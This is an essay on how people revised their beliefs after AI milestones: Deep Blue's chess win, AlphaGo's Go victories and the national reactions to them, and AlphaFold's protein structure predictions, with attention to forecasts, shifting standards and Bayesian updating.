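IBM's Deep Blue was a very narrow program. It generated its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line of play with a formula that mainly counted the pieces each side had left. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move, and played the move with the best result. In 1997 it could examine 200 million positions a second, according to the Washington Examiner, or about 36 billion in a typical three-minute turn.

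Kasparov and Deep Blue first met in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, but Kasparov won the match. Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* gives the score as 4 to 2. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ to 2½. It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match at normal tournament speed.

### What people made of the result

Kasparov changed his mind twice about the first game. In his essay for Time, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he describes Deep Blue giving up a pawn in a way he thought "wonderful and extremely human". He believed computers never made such sacrifices because they could not judge the long-term benefit, so he felt he was facing a new kind of intelligence. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back. This reassured him, and he used the usual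 weaknesses of computers against it for the rest of the match.

Kasparov's second change of mind was as reasonable as the first. The sacrifice was strong evidence of understanding only while he believed that a machine without understanding would never play it. Once he knew that a fast enough calculator would play it anyway, the likelihood ratio fell to about 1. Something similar seems to have happened in the rematch, where he took one move for a spark of human intelligence. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking machines*, the program had picked that move at random because it could not work out the best one.

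Scholars who knew how Deep Blue worked still disagreed about what it had shown. Simon told the New York Times that it was thinking. In his view, thought consists of recognizing patterns and searching selectively, and Deep Blue did some of both, since it discarded useless lines of play. The philosopher John Searle replied that chess is mathematically trivial, because every position has a best move, and that a machine that plays it well matters no more than a pocket calculator. The forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without being audited.

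Press reactions ranged from awe to mockery. *Kasparov deep blue funk*, in Time, called the loss of a single game in 1996 "species-defining". After that match, Science Musings (1996) noted relief in most commentaries that the human had won, with some underlying unease. A writer in Westword compared the machine to a glorified washer-dryer. *How hard is chess*, also in Time, said Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot, but conceded that machines could do many things people had thought only minds could do.

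Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, wrote his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* between the two matches. He said that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's forecast, since Deep Blue could not even define checkmate. But he thought the first match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the program's weaknesses, which takes the kind of abstraction the book was about. Davis added that his essential point would remain even if a later program beat people who played this way, as one did the following year. This is inconsistent, because if Kasparov's victory was evidence for the importance of abstraction, his defeat must be evidence against it, at least in chess.

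### Hofstadter's changes of mind

Hofstadter first publicly revised his view in the same New York Times report. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said, and he now realized that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In 1979 he had placed chess alongside music and literature as a creative pursuit, but he now ranked it below them because he thought music and literature required a soul. He also said he would find it terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level.

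Hofstadter's 1979 book dismissed the idea that a cheap machine might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written, a passage he revisits in *Sounds Like Bach*. The composer David Cope then wrote a program that imitated both composers. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas and found it disturbingly good. When he presented one mazurka by Chopin and one by the program to an audience at a leading music school, many of the faculty thought the program's piece was Chopin's. In the autumn of 1997, according to Stanford University, he held symposia there on whether programs for chess, Go, music, language and humour reproduced human thought or used tricks to get similar results.

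Hofstadter remained dismissive in public for years. In a 2013 interview, excerpted in Longreads' *The man who would teach machines to think*, he said, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", meaning that the program explained nothing about how people play. The post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* traces his private alarm back to at least 2014, when he told a group of Google engineers that AI terrified him. Anyone who read only his published criticism would have thought his views had barely changed.

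Hofstadter publicly reversed his view in 2023, in Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come near the human mind. Now he thought they might soon surpass it, perhaps in five years or in twenty, though he said he had no real way of knowing. He described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. He was also surprised that language models were "feed-forward", meaning that signals pass through the network in only one direction, because he would never have thought such a design could produce deep thinking. But in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat these systems as perfectly reliable authorities on the world.

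In 1996 he said that the chess result had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. When he later listed the supposedly unreachable goals that machines had reached, he began with Deep Blue and went on to Go, translation, answering difficult questions and writing poetry. Both judgments can be nearly right, because several pieces of weak evidence can together be strong. Someone who explains away each result as it comes will miss this combined effect. If each of the five results were independent evidence for machine intelligence within a few decades, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, one would raise a 10% belief only to about 14%, but all five would raise it to about 46%.

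### The argument about goalposts

The charge that sceptics moved the goalposts can be set out as an argument:

1. Before 1997, sceptics said that championship chess required intelligence.
2. In 1997 a machine played championship chess.
3. By the sceptics' own standard, therefore, the machine was intelligent.
4. The sceptics denied this and named a new test.
5. Their only reason for the change was that a machine had passed the old one.
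6. So they would reject any test a machine passed, and their denials tell us nothing about machines.

Hofstadter treated chess as a test of machine intelligence, but not all the sceptics did. Searle had argued since 1980 that a program could behave exactly as if it understood something without understanding it, so chess was never his test. When one critic names chess and another names poetry years later, it may look as if a single group has changed its test, although neither critic has changed position. Repeated cross-sectional surveys have the same problem because they sample different people each time.

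The step to the third line is weaker than it looks. Someone who says that chess requires intelligence is making a claim about the world that may be false. When a machine without general intelligence wins, one consistent response is to give up the claim, as Hofstadter did. Calling the machine intelligent would make sense only if he had defined intelligence by chess, and the joke about poetry shows that he meant something broader.

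The reply about brute force matters for premise 5. People correctly learned from Deep Blue that enough calculation can replace whatever human champions do. Levy had experienced this himself. His quiet, far-sighted moves beat the programs of 1978, but by 1989 the machine could calculate too much for them to work. McCarthy's letter also shows that the complaint about brute force is much older than Deep Blue, so at least some of those who discounted the victory had a reason that predated it.

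The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to one version of this reply, that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it didn't play like a human. In *Intuition pumps and other tools for thinking*, he points out that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain finds good moves, not even Kasparov, so there is no evidence that his methods are entirely unlike the machine's. He also mocks people who found chess trivial compared with art once the champion was a computer. His objection doesn't answer Davis's point, because we don't need to know how Kasparov thinks to check that a program can't explain checkmate.

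Pointing to brute force can still be an excuse if people conclude only that chess doesn't need a mind. Other tasks that seem to need one may not either, and machines may manage them sooner than expected. Suppose a critic has a list of tasks that he thinks need a mind. He is 80% sure that his judgment about such tasks is right 95% of the time, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. Before Deep Blue, he should be 86% sure that composing fine music needs a mind. After chess proves him wrong, his confidence in his judgment should fall from 80% to 29%, and his confidence about music should fall to 63%. If he crosses chess off the list but stays at 86% on music, he has revised his beliefs too little.

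Two questions therefore help to separate revision from rationalization. Did the person state the standard beforehand, including any condition about how the machine must do the task? And did related beliefs also change? Searle does well on the first, and he had no reason to change his view of machine consciousness because of a result he thought irrelevant to it. But his argument does not predict what machines will be able to do. Hofstadter stated his standard clearly and admitted that it had failed. He was slower to revise related beliefs, since in 1996 he moved his standard to music and literature with much of his old confidence. But he said then what would trouble him next, and when machines began to write well, he did not move the standard again. That counts against the sixth line of the argument, at least in his case.

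### Does reading about AI change what seems human?

In 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants in all, that tested whether ordinary people do something similar. They first asked people how capable humans and AI were on 20 traits. Participants rated humans higher on every trait, but the gap was small for some, such as using logic or language, and large for others, such as having a personality or a sense of morality. Santoro and Monin called the traits with small gaps shared and those with large gaps distinctive.

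In the main test, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes it, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin named this the AI effect, but they were measuring beliefs about people, while the older sense of the term concerns what counts as intelligence in a machine.

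The result suggests that people shift towards whatever machines lack even when they have no failed forecast to defend, so wounded pride cannot fully explain what critics did after Deep Blue. It does not show that the shift is irrational. Participants could have read "essential to being human" as meaning what sets humans apart, in which case learning that machines can use logic is a good reason to put more weight on personality. They could also have read it as meaning what matters most in a human life, in which case an article about machines should make no difference. They also gave their ratings soon after reading a single article, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will grow used to AI and stop adjusting their idea of humanity.

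Later research suggests that the direction of the effect depends on what the machine is like. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants attributed more humanlike minds to AI agents that showed social and emotional abilities. They then saw actual people, such as employees, as less human and were more willing to mistreat them. When the agents had abilities that no human could have, this dehumanizing effect weakened and participants tended to contrast people with machines instead. These studies measured how human other people seemed, not which traits participants considered essential to being human, so they do not directly contradict Santoro and Monin. But they make it risky to generalize from chess, because a machine that searches 200 million positions a second is easy to contrast with a person, while a chatbot that sounds sympathetic may not be.

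## Go, 2014 to 2019: a sudden result and a national reaction

In the 1990s Paul Saffo had suggested that people might turn to the board game Go as the next test after chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Deep Blue's method works badly in Go. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program cannot search far ahead. Simple formulas, such as counting pieces, also fail to show who is winning.

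### Ten years away

In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, guessed that a machine would need about ten years to beat the best Go players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong program Crazy Stone, also guessed "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like making predictions. Hsu was about right, while Coulom's date was about eight years too late. Someone who assumes a constant yearly chance of success could reasonably give the same estimate seven years later, but Go programs had improved a good deal in the meantime, which was a reason to expect a shorter wait.

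Many players seem to have thought much as Coulom did. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Toby Manning of the British Go Association said in January 2016 that players had expected programs to need "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level. He had already refereed a match in October 2015 in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Both Manning and Fan had expected Fan to win. According to Wikipedia, no program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap (extra stones that the weaker player places at the start). DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper on the program.

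AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One network, trained first on human games, proposed promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the others. The second estimated who was likely to win from a given position, which earlier programs had no good formula for. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself.

### A missed trend or a real jump?

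*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on the website computer-go.info, tracked leading programs from 1989 through their public games against people of known rank. At the end of 1997, for instance, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave the program Handtalk a head start of 11 stones. Two lost, which suggests that Handtalk played like a middling amateur. From about 2000 to 2006 faster processors hardly helped, but a new search method then let programs benefit from them again. In late 2014 programmers began to try neural networks. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the best players.

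AlphaGo was well above this trend. A Go forum member noted in Uberdude's thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016) that AlphaGo had given the best rival programs a four-stone head start and still won about 80% of the games. One stone is worth roughly one amateur grade, so AlphaGo was more than four grades stronger than its rivals.

Part of the gap came from hardware. At one event in November 2014 the programs ran on laptops with two-core processors, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan. DeepMind also had a large research team, while most earlier programs were the work of a few people. The jump was real, but much of it came from this greater effort. A forecaster who simply extended the earlier trend was therefore predicting what small teams would do with modest computers. She could not have known about DeepMind's project, but once neural networks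 had begun to work in 2014, she could have allowed for a rich company joining in.

### Betting on Lee Sedol

DeepMind had arranged for AlphaGo to play Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. Of the 113 people who voted in Uberdude's poll, 80 expected Lee to win, 23 expected AlphaGo to win, and 10 thought it too close to call. Only 12 predicted the actual result, a 4–1 win for AlphaGo. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, would have bet on Lee but thought it quite possible that AlphaGo would reach the top "within a year or two".

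The sceptics had a good case if they were judging the program that beat Fan. One forum member reported that a ratings site gave Fan a 3% chance in a game against Lee. Another read off a chart in DeepMind's paper that AlphaGo was about 250 rating points stronger than Fan. By the usual rating formula, these figures give the October version about a 12% chance of winning any one game against Lee, and little more than a 1% chance of winning the match. To win four games in five, it probably had to gain something like 600 points by March. (All of this is rough, because the two ratings come from different scales.)

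The forecast depended almost entirely on how much AlphaGo would improve with five more months of work. Uberdude guessed that it had risen from about 3-dan, a strong amateur level, in February 2015 to perhaps 8-dan in October, and expected smaller gains from then on. Another member pointed out that AlphaGo would get stronger before March and Lee would not, and doubted that Google meant to lose the million-dollar prize. A majority for Lee was defensible on this evidence, but it is harder to defend the confidence of the 64 voters who expected him to win 5–0 or 4–1, or of Lee himself, who was confident of 5–0 according to The Korea Herald's *Reality check*. In February a government-funded South Korean report, Kim, Ahn and Chu's *AlphaGo의 인공지능* (2016), had already warned that human superiority at Go might end surprisingly soon.

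AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. After the first game, Lee said, "I did not think that I could lose" (Yoon, *Google's AlphaGo scores surprise win against world go champion in first game*, 2016). Jiang Zhujiu, another top-ranked professional, told Zhu (2016) that machines were bound to overtake people eventually. He had thought AlphaGo might win a game, but had expected that win to come in the fifth.

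The final forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a public forecasting question with 571 participants, gave AlphaGo a 98% chance of winning the match, but the question closed when AlphaGo already led 2–0. Even someone who thought every game was a coin toss would have given it 87.5% by then, so the final forecast is very weak evidence of what the forecasters believed in February.

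### Move 37

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Early in a game, players usually place stones on the third line from the edge to secure territory along the side, or on the fourth to gain influence over the centre. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. By traditional teaching this was a bad trade, because Lee could take solid territory underneath while AlphaGo gained only uncertain prospects in the centre. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake, but the stone proved well placed much later in the game, and AlphaGo won.

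DeepMind said that the network trained on human games gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play there. That figure measures how unusual the move was for a human, not how surprising AlphaGo's win was. Many people supposed that a program trained on human games could only imitate them. A pure imitator would almost never play such an unusual move, so the move was strong evidence against that belief. It was weaker evidence about machine creativity in general, since AlphaGo found it through search and practice in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

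Outside Go, people disagreed about how much to conclude from the victory. Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, called it "a relatively narrow achievement". Yudkowsky had said after the Fan match that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, was a sign of short timelines. Littman was right about the program, which could only play Go. But its learning method was much less narrow, and better evidence of that came in October 2017, when DeepMind revealed a version that had learned entirely by playing itself. Grace notes that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked player, China's Ke Jie, that May.

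### South Korea's week of shock

Lynn, writing when AlphaGo led 2–0, described palpable shock in Go circles. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who said that many people had spent the night drinking. According to The Korea Herald's editorial, many Koreans feared that AI would soon replace people in intellectual jobs, and some feared for humanity's existence. The editorial called these fears overblown and expressed more concern that South Korea lagged behind other countries in AI.

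Curiosity rose too. Google reported that sales of Go boards surged in South Korea and that tens of millions of people in China watched the games live. In *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, the historian Maeng (2018) describes the interest in AI as unprecedented.

It is much harder to say what Koreans came to believe. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, cites news reports that many Koreans now feared AI more. She also cites a British Science Association survey published that week, in which 60% of respondents feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity, but the survey gave figures for only one date. *Us vs. Them* (2017) used the match as a case study of how people perceive AI and why they fear it, but this cannot replace a poll taken both before and after the match.

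Newspapers offer a longer record, though they show what editors printed rather than what the public believed. For *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017), Soo-Sang Lee coded 525 articles that two Korean dailies published between January 2016 and June 2017. The main policy issues included the disappearance of jobs, harm from errors or misuse, and the need to reform education. The AlphaGo match was one of seven broad themes, so the discussion had spread beyond Go.

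Some increase in worry was warranted. As with chess, people who had thought that Go needed a human mind now had reason to be less sure that other tasks, including office work, needed one. Nobody can tell whether Koreans overreacted, because no panel survey recorded the probabilities they held before and after the match. Nor can anyone tell how long the fear lasted without that data, though the interest clearly outlived the match.

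### Did AlphaGo cause the spending?

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the South Korean government said it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on the AI industry by 2020. The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* reports that at a "hastily-arranged" meeting, President Park Geun-hye said AlphaGo was a wake-up call. Samsung, LG, Hyundai and three other large companies agreed to join a new research centre. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes Park saying Korean society was "ironically lucky", because it had learned from the defeat how much AI mattered while there was still time to act.

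The speed of the announcement is good evidence that AlphaGo determined its date. But AlphaGo was probably not the only cause, since a five-year programme with six companies is unlikely to have been designed in two days. The research centre was reportedly in preparation before the match. Korea Exposé also points out that talk of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a slogan of the World Economic Forum's founder, had reached the country months earlier. The match probably brought plans forward and may have made them larger, though by how much depends on what officials would have proposed without it.

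The sum was modest, at about 0.01% of the country's yearly output when spread over five years. The commitment to AI outlasted Park, who lost office in 2017. OpenGov Asia reports that in May 2018 the science ministry announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure. The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) then set aside 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in 2020, 50% more than in 2019. The three budgets cover different things, so they do not form a trend, but the continued funding suggests that the government's first response was more than panic.

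The claim that AlphaGo's wins caused a national reaction is weaker for China. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, and on 20 July the State Council issued a national plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race. The phrase also appears in Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

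AI was already a priority for the Chinese state before the defeat, which is evidence against the view that the defeat caused the plan. The State Council had listed AI among eleven priority areas in its "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Fan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) adds that China's technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set its targets. Other governments were also acting, including Canada's, which announced a national AI strategy in March 2017 without a defeat at Go to prompt it.

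Axios also reports that the authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat, which would be odd if they wanted to use the match to rouse the public, although millions had already watched Lee lose. AlphaGo may well have helped Chinese officials win an argument they were already making. Public documents can't settle that, because they don't record what persuaded the people who drafted the plan.

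### How professionals changed their play

Go professionals left a much better record, because every move they play shows what they believe about good moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game.

To score a professional's move, the researchers used KataGo, a later program stronger than any human, to choose a move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional's move scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the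 database, then subtracted its number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scores 50.

The quality of players' moves had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored on average 0.61 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09. These amounts are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

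The obvious explanation is that professionals memorised the computer's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved.
- Moves 21 to 50 had improved as well, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21.
- Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
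- They added 600,000 computer moves to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Memorisation therefore cannot fully explain the improvement, though players could have picked up general habits from the programs without understanding the reasons for them. The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw AI play, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

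The timing also leaves some doubt about what changed. Karlsson cites earlier work by Shin and two co-authors suggesting that Leela Zero, a free program that players could run themselves, helped them more than AlphaGo did because it showed the reasoning behind its moves. Professionals may have accepted in March 2016 that machines played better, but been unable to act on it until they had such a tool. Manning had predicted in January 2016 that players would want the software to find out where they had gone wrong. On the whole, the professionals' response looks proportionate. They stopped trusting some of what they had learned, tried other moves, and played better by the best available measure.

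Lee responded in much the same way at first. In 2016 he said that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he must study Go more. In November 2019 he retired at 36, telling South Korea's Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had also been in a dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. By then most professionals agreed that AI could not be defeated but kept playing, which suggests that Lee differed from them mainly in how much being the best mattered to him.

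## Protein structure prediction, 2018 to 2024: a surprise measured by an agreed test

After Go, DeepMind turned to working out the shapes of proteins, a problem in biology on which researchers had been scoring predictions since 1994. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that laboratories have published about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins. A computer cannot try every shape, because even a short chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible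 shapes.

The contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), takes place every two years. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have found, or are about to find, but have not published. They send out the amino-acid sequences, and entrants usually have three weeks to return their predictions. The contest is double-blind, meaning that entrants cannot see the experimental structures and the independent assessors do not know who made each prediction (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

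The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% would score about 84. A random guess scores 20 to 30, and a score above 50 usually means the overall shape is right. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experiment, since experiments have errors too.

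Until 2016 the winning team's average rarely passed 40. DeepMind first entered in 2018, and its program, AlphaFold, averaged nearly 60. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, averaged nearly 90.

Both programs relied on evolutionary evidence. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species gives clues about which parts lie close together. The 2018 program predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and then looked for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold2 used a single network to predict three-dimensional coordinates from the related sequences and to estimate the likely error at each point.

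### One expert's forecasts

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who entered his own program in 2018, wrote long essays after both contests. In the first, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he judged that AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. He did not think the problem was solved. He wrote that if the trend continued, predicting a protein's overall shape, at least, might be solved in four years, which he defined as an average score of about 85. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. He also thought people were perhaps too optimistic after the contest, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

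Two years later, the best predictions scored about 85 even on the hardest proteins. Before the 2020 conference, AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and he guessed that its median score was about 80. The actual median was 92.4. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he wrote that he had never thought he would see science move so fast.

Some people cited AlQuraishi's 2018 essay as a successful prediction, but he told them it wasn't. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and AlphaFold2 reached 1.6 in 2020. He had not expected that accuracy before the end of the decade, and might have called it impossible without simulating the physics. His readers were partly right, since AlphaFold2 reached his mark of 85 only two years before the date he had suggested. But while many of Tetlock's experts claimed better forecasts than they had made, AlQuraishi played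 his down. He admits that he never wrote down his expectation about the late 2020s, so that part rests on memory, but hindsight bias would more likely have made him understate his surprise than exaggerate it.

He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate whether he changed his mind by the right amount. He also revised beliefs related to the one that had failed. A month earlier he would have predicted that AlphaFold2 would do poorly at showing how a small mutation changes a protein's shape, and now he was unsure. He had been fairly pessimistic about using programs like it to design new proteins, and became less so. He conceded that the core of his field had been "blown to pieces". AlphaFold2 had not solved the version of the problem he had cared about most for over a decade, predicting a shape from a single sequence without the help of related proteins. But he thought this version would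 now interest few people outside the field.

His views on other questions barely changed. He did not expect AlphaFold2 to transform drug discovery soon, because most of the cost comes later, in biological tests and trials. How a protein chain folds was still an open scientific problem, which might take five years or a hundred to solve.

CASP's organisers also revised their belief that only physics-based methods could reach atomic accuracy. They had added a category for refining rough predictions in 2008 because of that belief. In their report on the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) wrote that the results suggested it was wrong.

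### What "solved" meant

Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* quoted John Moult, CASP's founder, as saying in 2020, "In some sense the problem is solved." The organisers' later report limited the claim to single proteins with a stable shape. In the International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14*, the crystallographer John Helliwell accepted that there had been a dramatic advance but asked what exactly it was.

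Part of the dispute was over what "protein folding" meant. AlQuraishi pointed out that people used the term for at least five problems: predicting the shape of one section of a protein, the shape of a whole protein, the shape of a group of proteins bound together, the different shapes a protein can take, and the steps by which it folds. He thought AlphaFold2 had solved the problem for whole single proteins and that most of the rest was now engineering, meaning that experts knew roughly what to do, however long it might take. He made an exception for the folding steps, and possibly for the different shapes.

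Sceptics were mostly not inventing new standards, as people had accused AI's critics of doing after Deep Blue. At least five of the main reservations were on record before 2020:

| Reservation | Who recorded it earlier | Position after the 2020 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a shape does not explain how the chain folds | AlQuraishi, 2018 | Still true |
| The method needs the sequences of related proteins | AlQuraishi, 2018 | Much weaker, though accuracy still tended to fall with fewer than about 30 sequences |
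| Predictions are too imprecise for designing drugs | AlQuraishi, 2018 | Still true for many drugs |
| Programs ignore the other molecules around a protein | Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2019 | Still true of AlphaFold2 |
| Nobody knows quite what the network has learned | Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2019 | Still true |

The organisers had an answer to the first reservation. Some biologists believed that a protein must follow a special route to its final shape, because it could never find that shape by trying all the others. The organisers called this a fallacy, because the chain loses energy as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape. Researchers had also designed many new proteins without designing a route for them, and those proteins folded. This is a good reason to think that a program can predict the shape without knowing the route. But the route itself remains unexplained,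 so a biologist who wanted to understand folding could accept every score and still say that the problem was open.

One objection does seem to set a new standard. AlQuraishi recalls Twitter comments to the effect of "call me when this hits 0.2Å". In 2018 he had estimated that drug design needs an accuracy of about 1 ångström, and many biologists can work with 3 or 4.

Enthusiasts were also flexible about what counted as a solution. The organisers wrote in 2019 that the methods of 2018 "essentially solve" the problem of predicting a single protein's overall fold, provided biologists know enough related sequences. In 2021 they again announced a solution to the classical problem, this time with atomic accuracy. Both statements are defensible, but someone who read only the headlines could have revised their beliefs twice in response to what sounded like the same news.

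By 2024, AlphaFold3 could model proteins together with DNA and other molecules, but AI still could not simulate how proteins change over time. In *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, published that year, the structural biologist Paul Adams said AlphaFold "changed everything and nothing". In 2026, researchers at ISTA, an Austrian institute, were combining AlphaFold with experimental data to model how proteins move.

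### What structural biologists did next

Hill and Stein cite Cavalli (2024), who found that prediction laboratories run by life scientists responded to the first AlphaFold by hiring more computer scientists. By the 2020 contest, other groups had surpassed AlphaFold's 2018 performance, and some had put their programs online for anyone to use.

DeepMind's release of AlphaFold2's code and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 was the larger test of biologists' beliefs. A year later, the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. If biologists had thought the predictions were as good as experiments for every purpose, they would likely have stopped doing many experiments.

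Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of new deposits did not fall, and the leading journals kept publishing them. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so biologists were not merely finishing old projects. They also hardly moved towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they chose fell by one point, while the score's standard deviation is over ten.

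The same biologists were using the predictions heavily, which suggests that this was not underreaction. In X-ray crystallography, the most common experimental method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern, which is much easier if they start from a similar structure. For proteins unlike any already solved, just under half of the projects used this shortcut before July 2021, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, when researchers used the shortcut on proteins without a close solved relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time. AlQuraishi had predicted in 2020 that crystallography would benefit at first, and that demand for it would fall after three to five years. The data do not yet show that fall.

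Biologists also had good reason to keep checking the predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), cited by Hill and Stein, compared about 100 predicted and experimental structures and found that about 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Berkeley Lab, some of whose scientists took part in the comparison, describes the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". But Hill and Stein acknowledge that established scientists may also prefer the work they trained for, and counting deposits cannot distinguish that motive from reasonable doubt.

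Hill and Stein looked for effects outside structural biology by comparing proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that did. The second group serves as a control because AlphaFold2 added little new information about it. The number of papers on proteins without a prior structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to the control group. Early-stage drug research on those proteins showed no similar rise up to 2024, though the estimates are noisy and companies leave much of their work unpublished. AlQuraishi's caution about drugs has held up so far.

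Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold2 led experimenters to study new kinds of proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, studied 245,396 structures and found that it did. They counted a protein as new if no one had deposited a structure from its group of similar proteins more than a year earlier. The share of new proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release and by late 2024 was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence.

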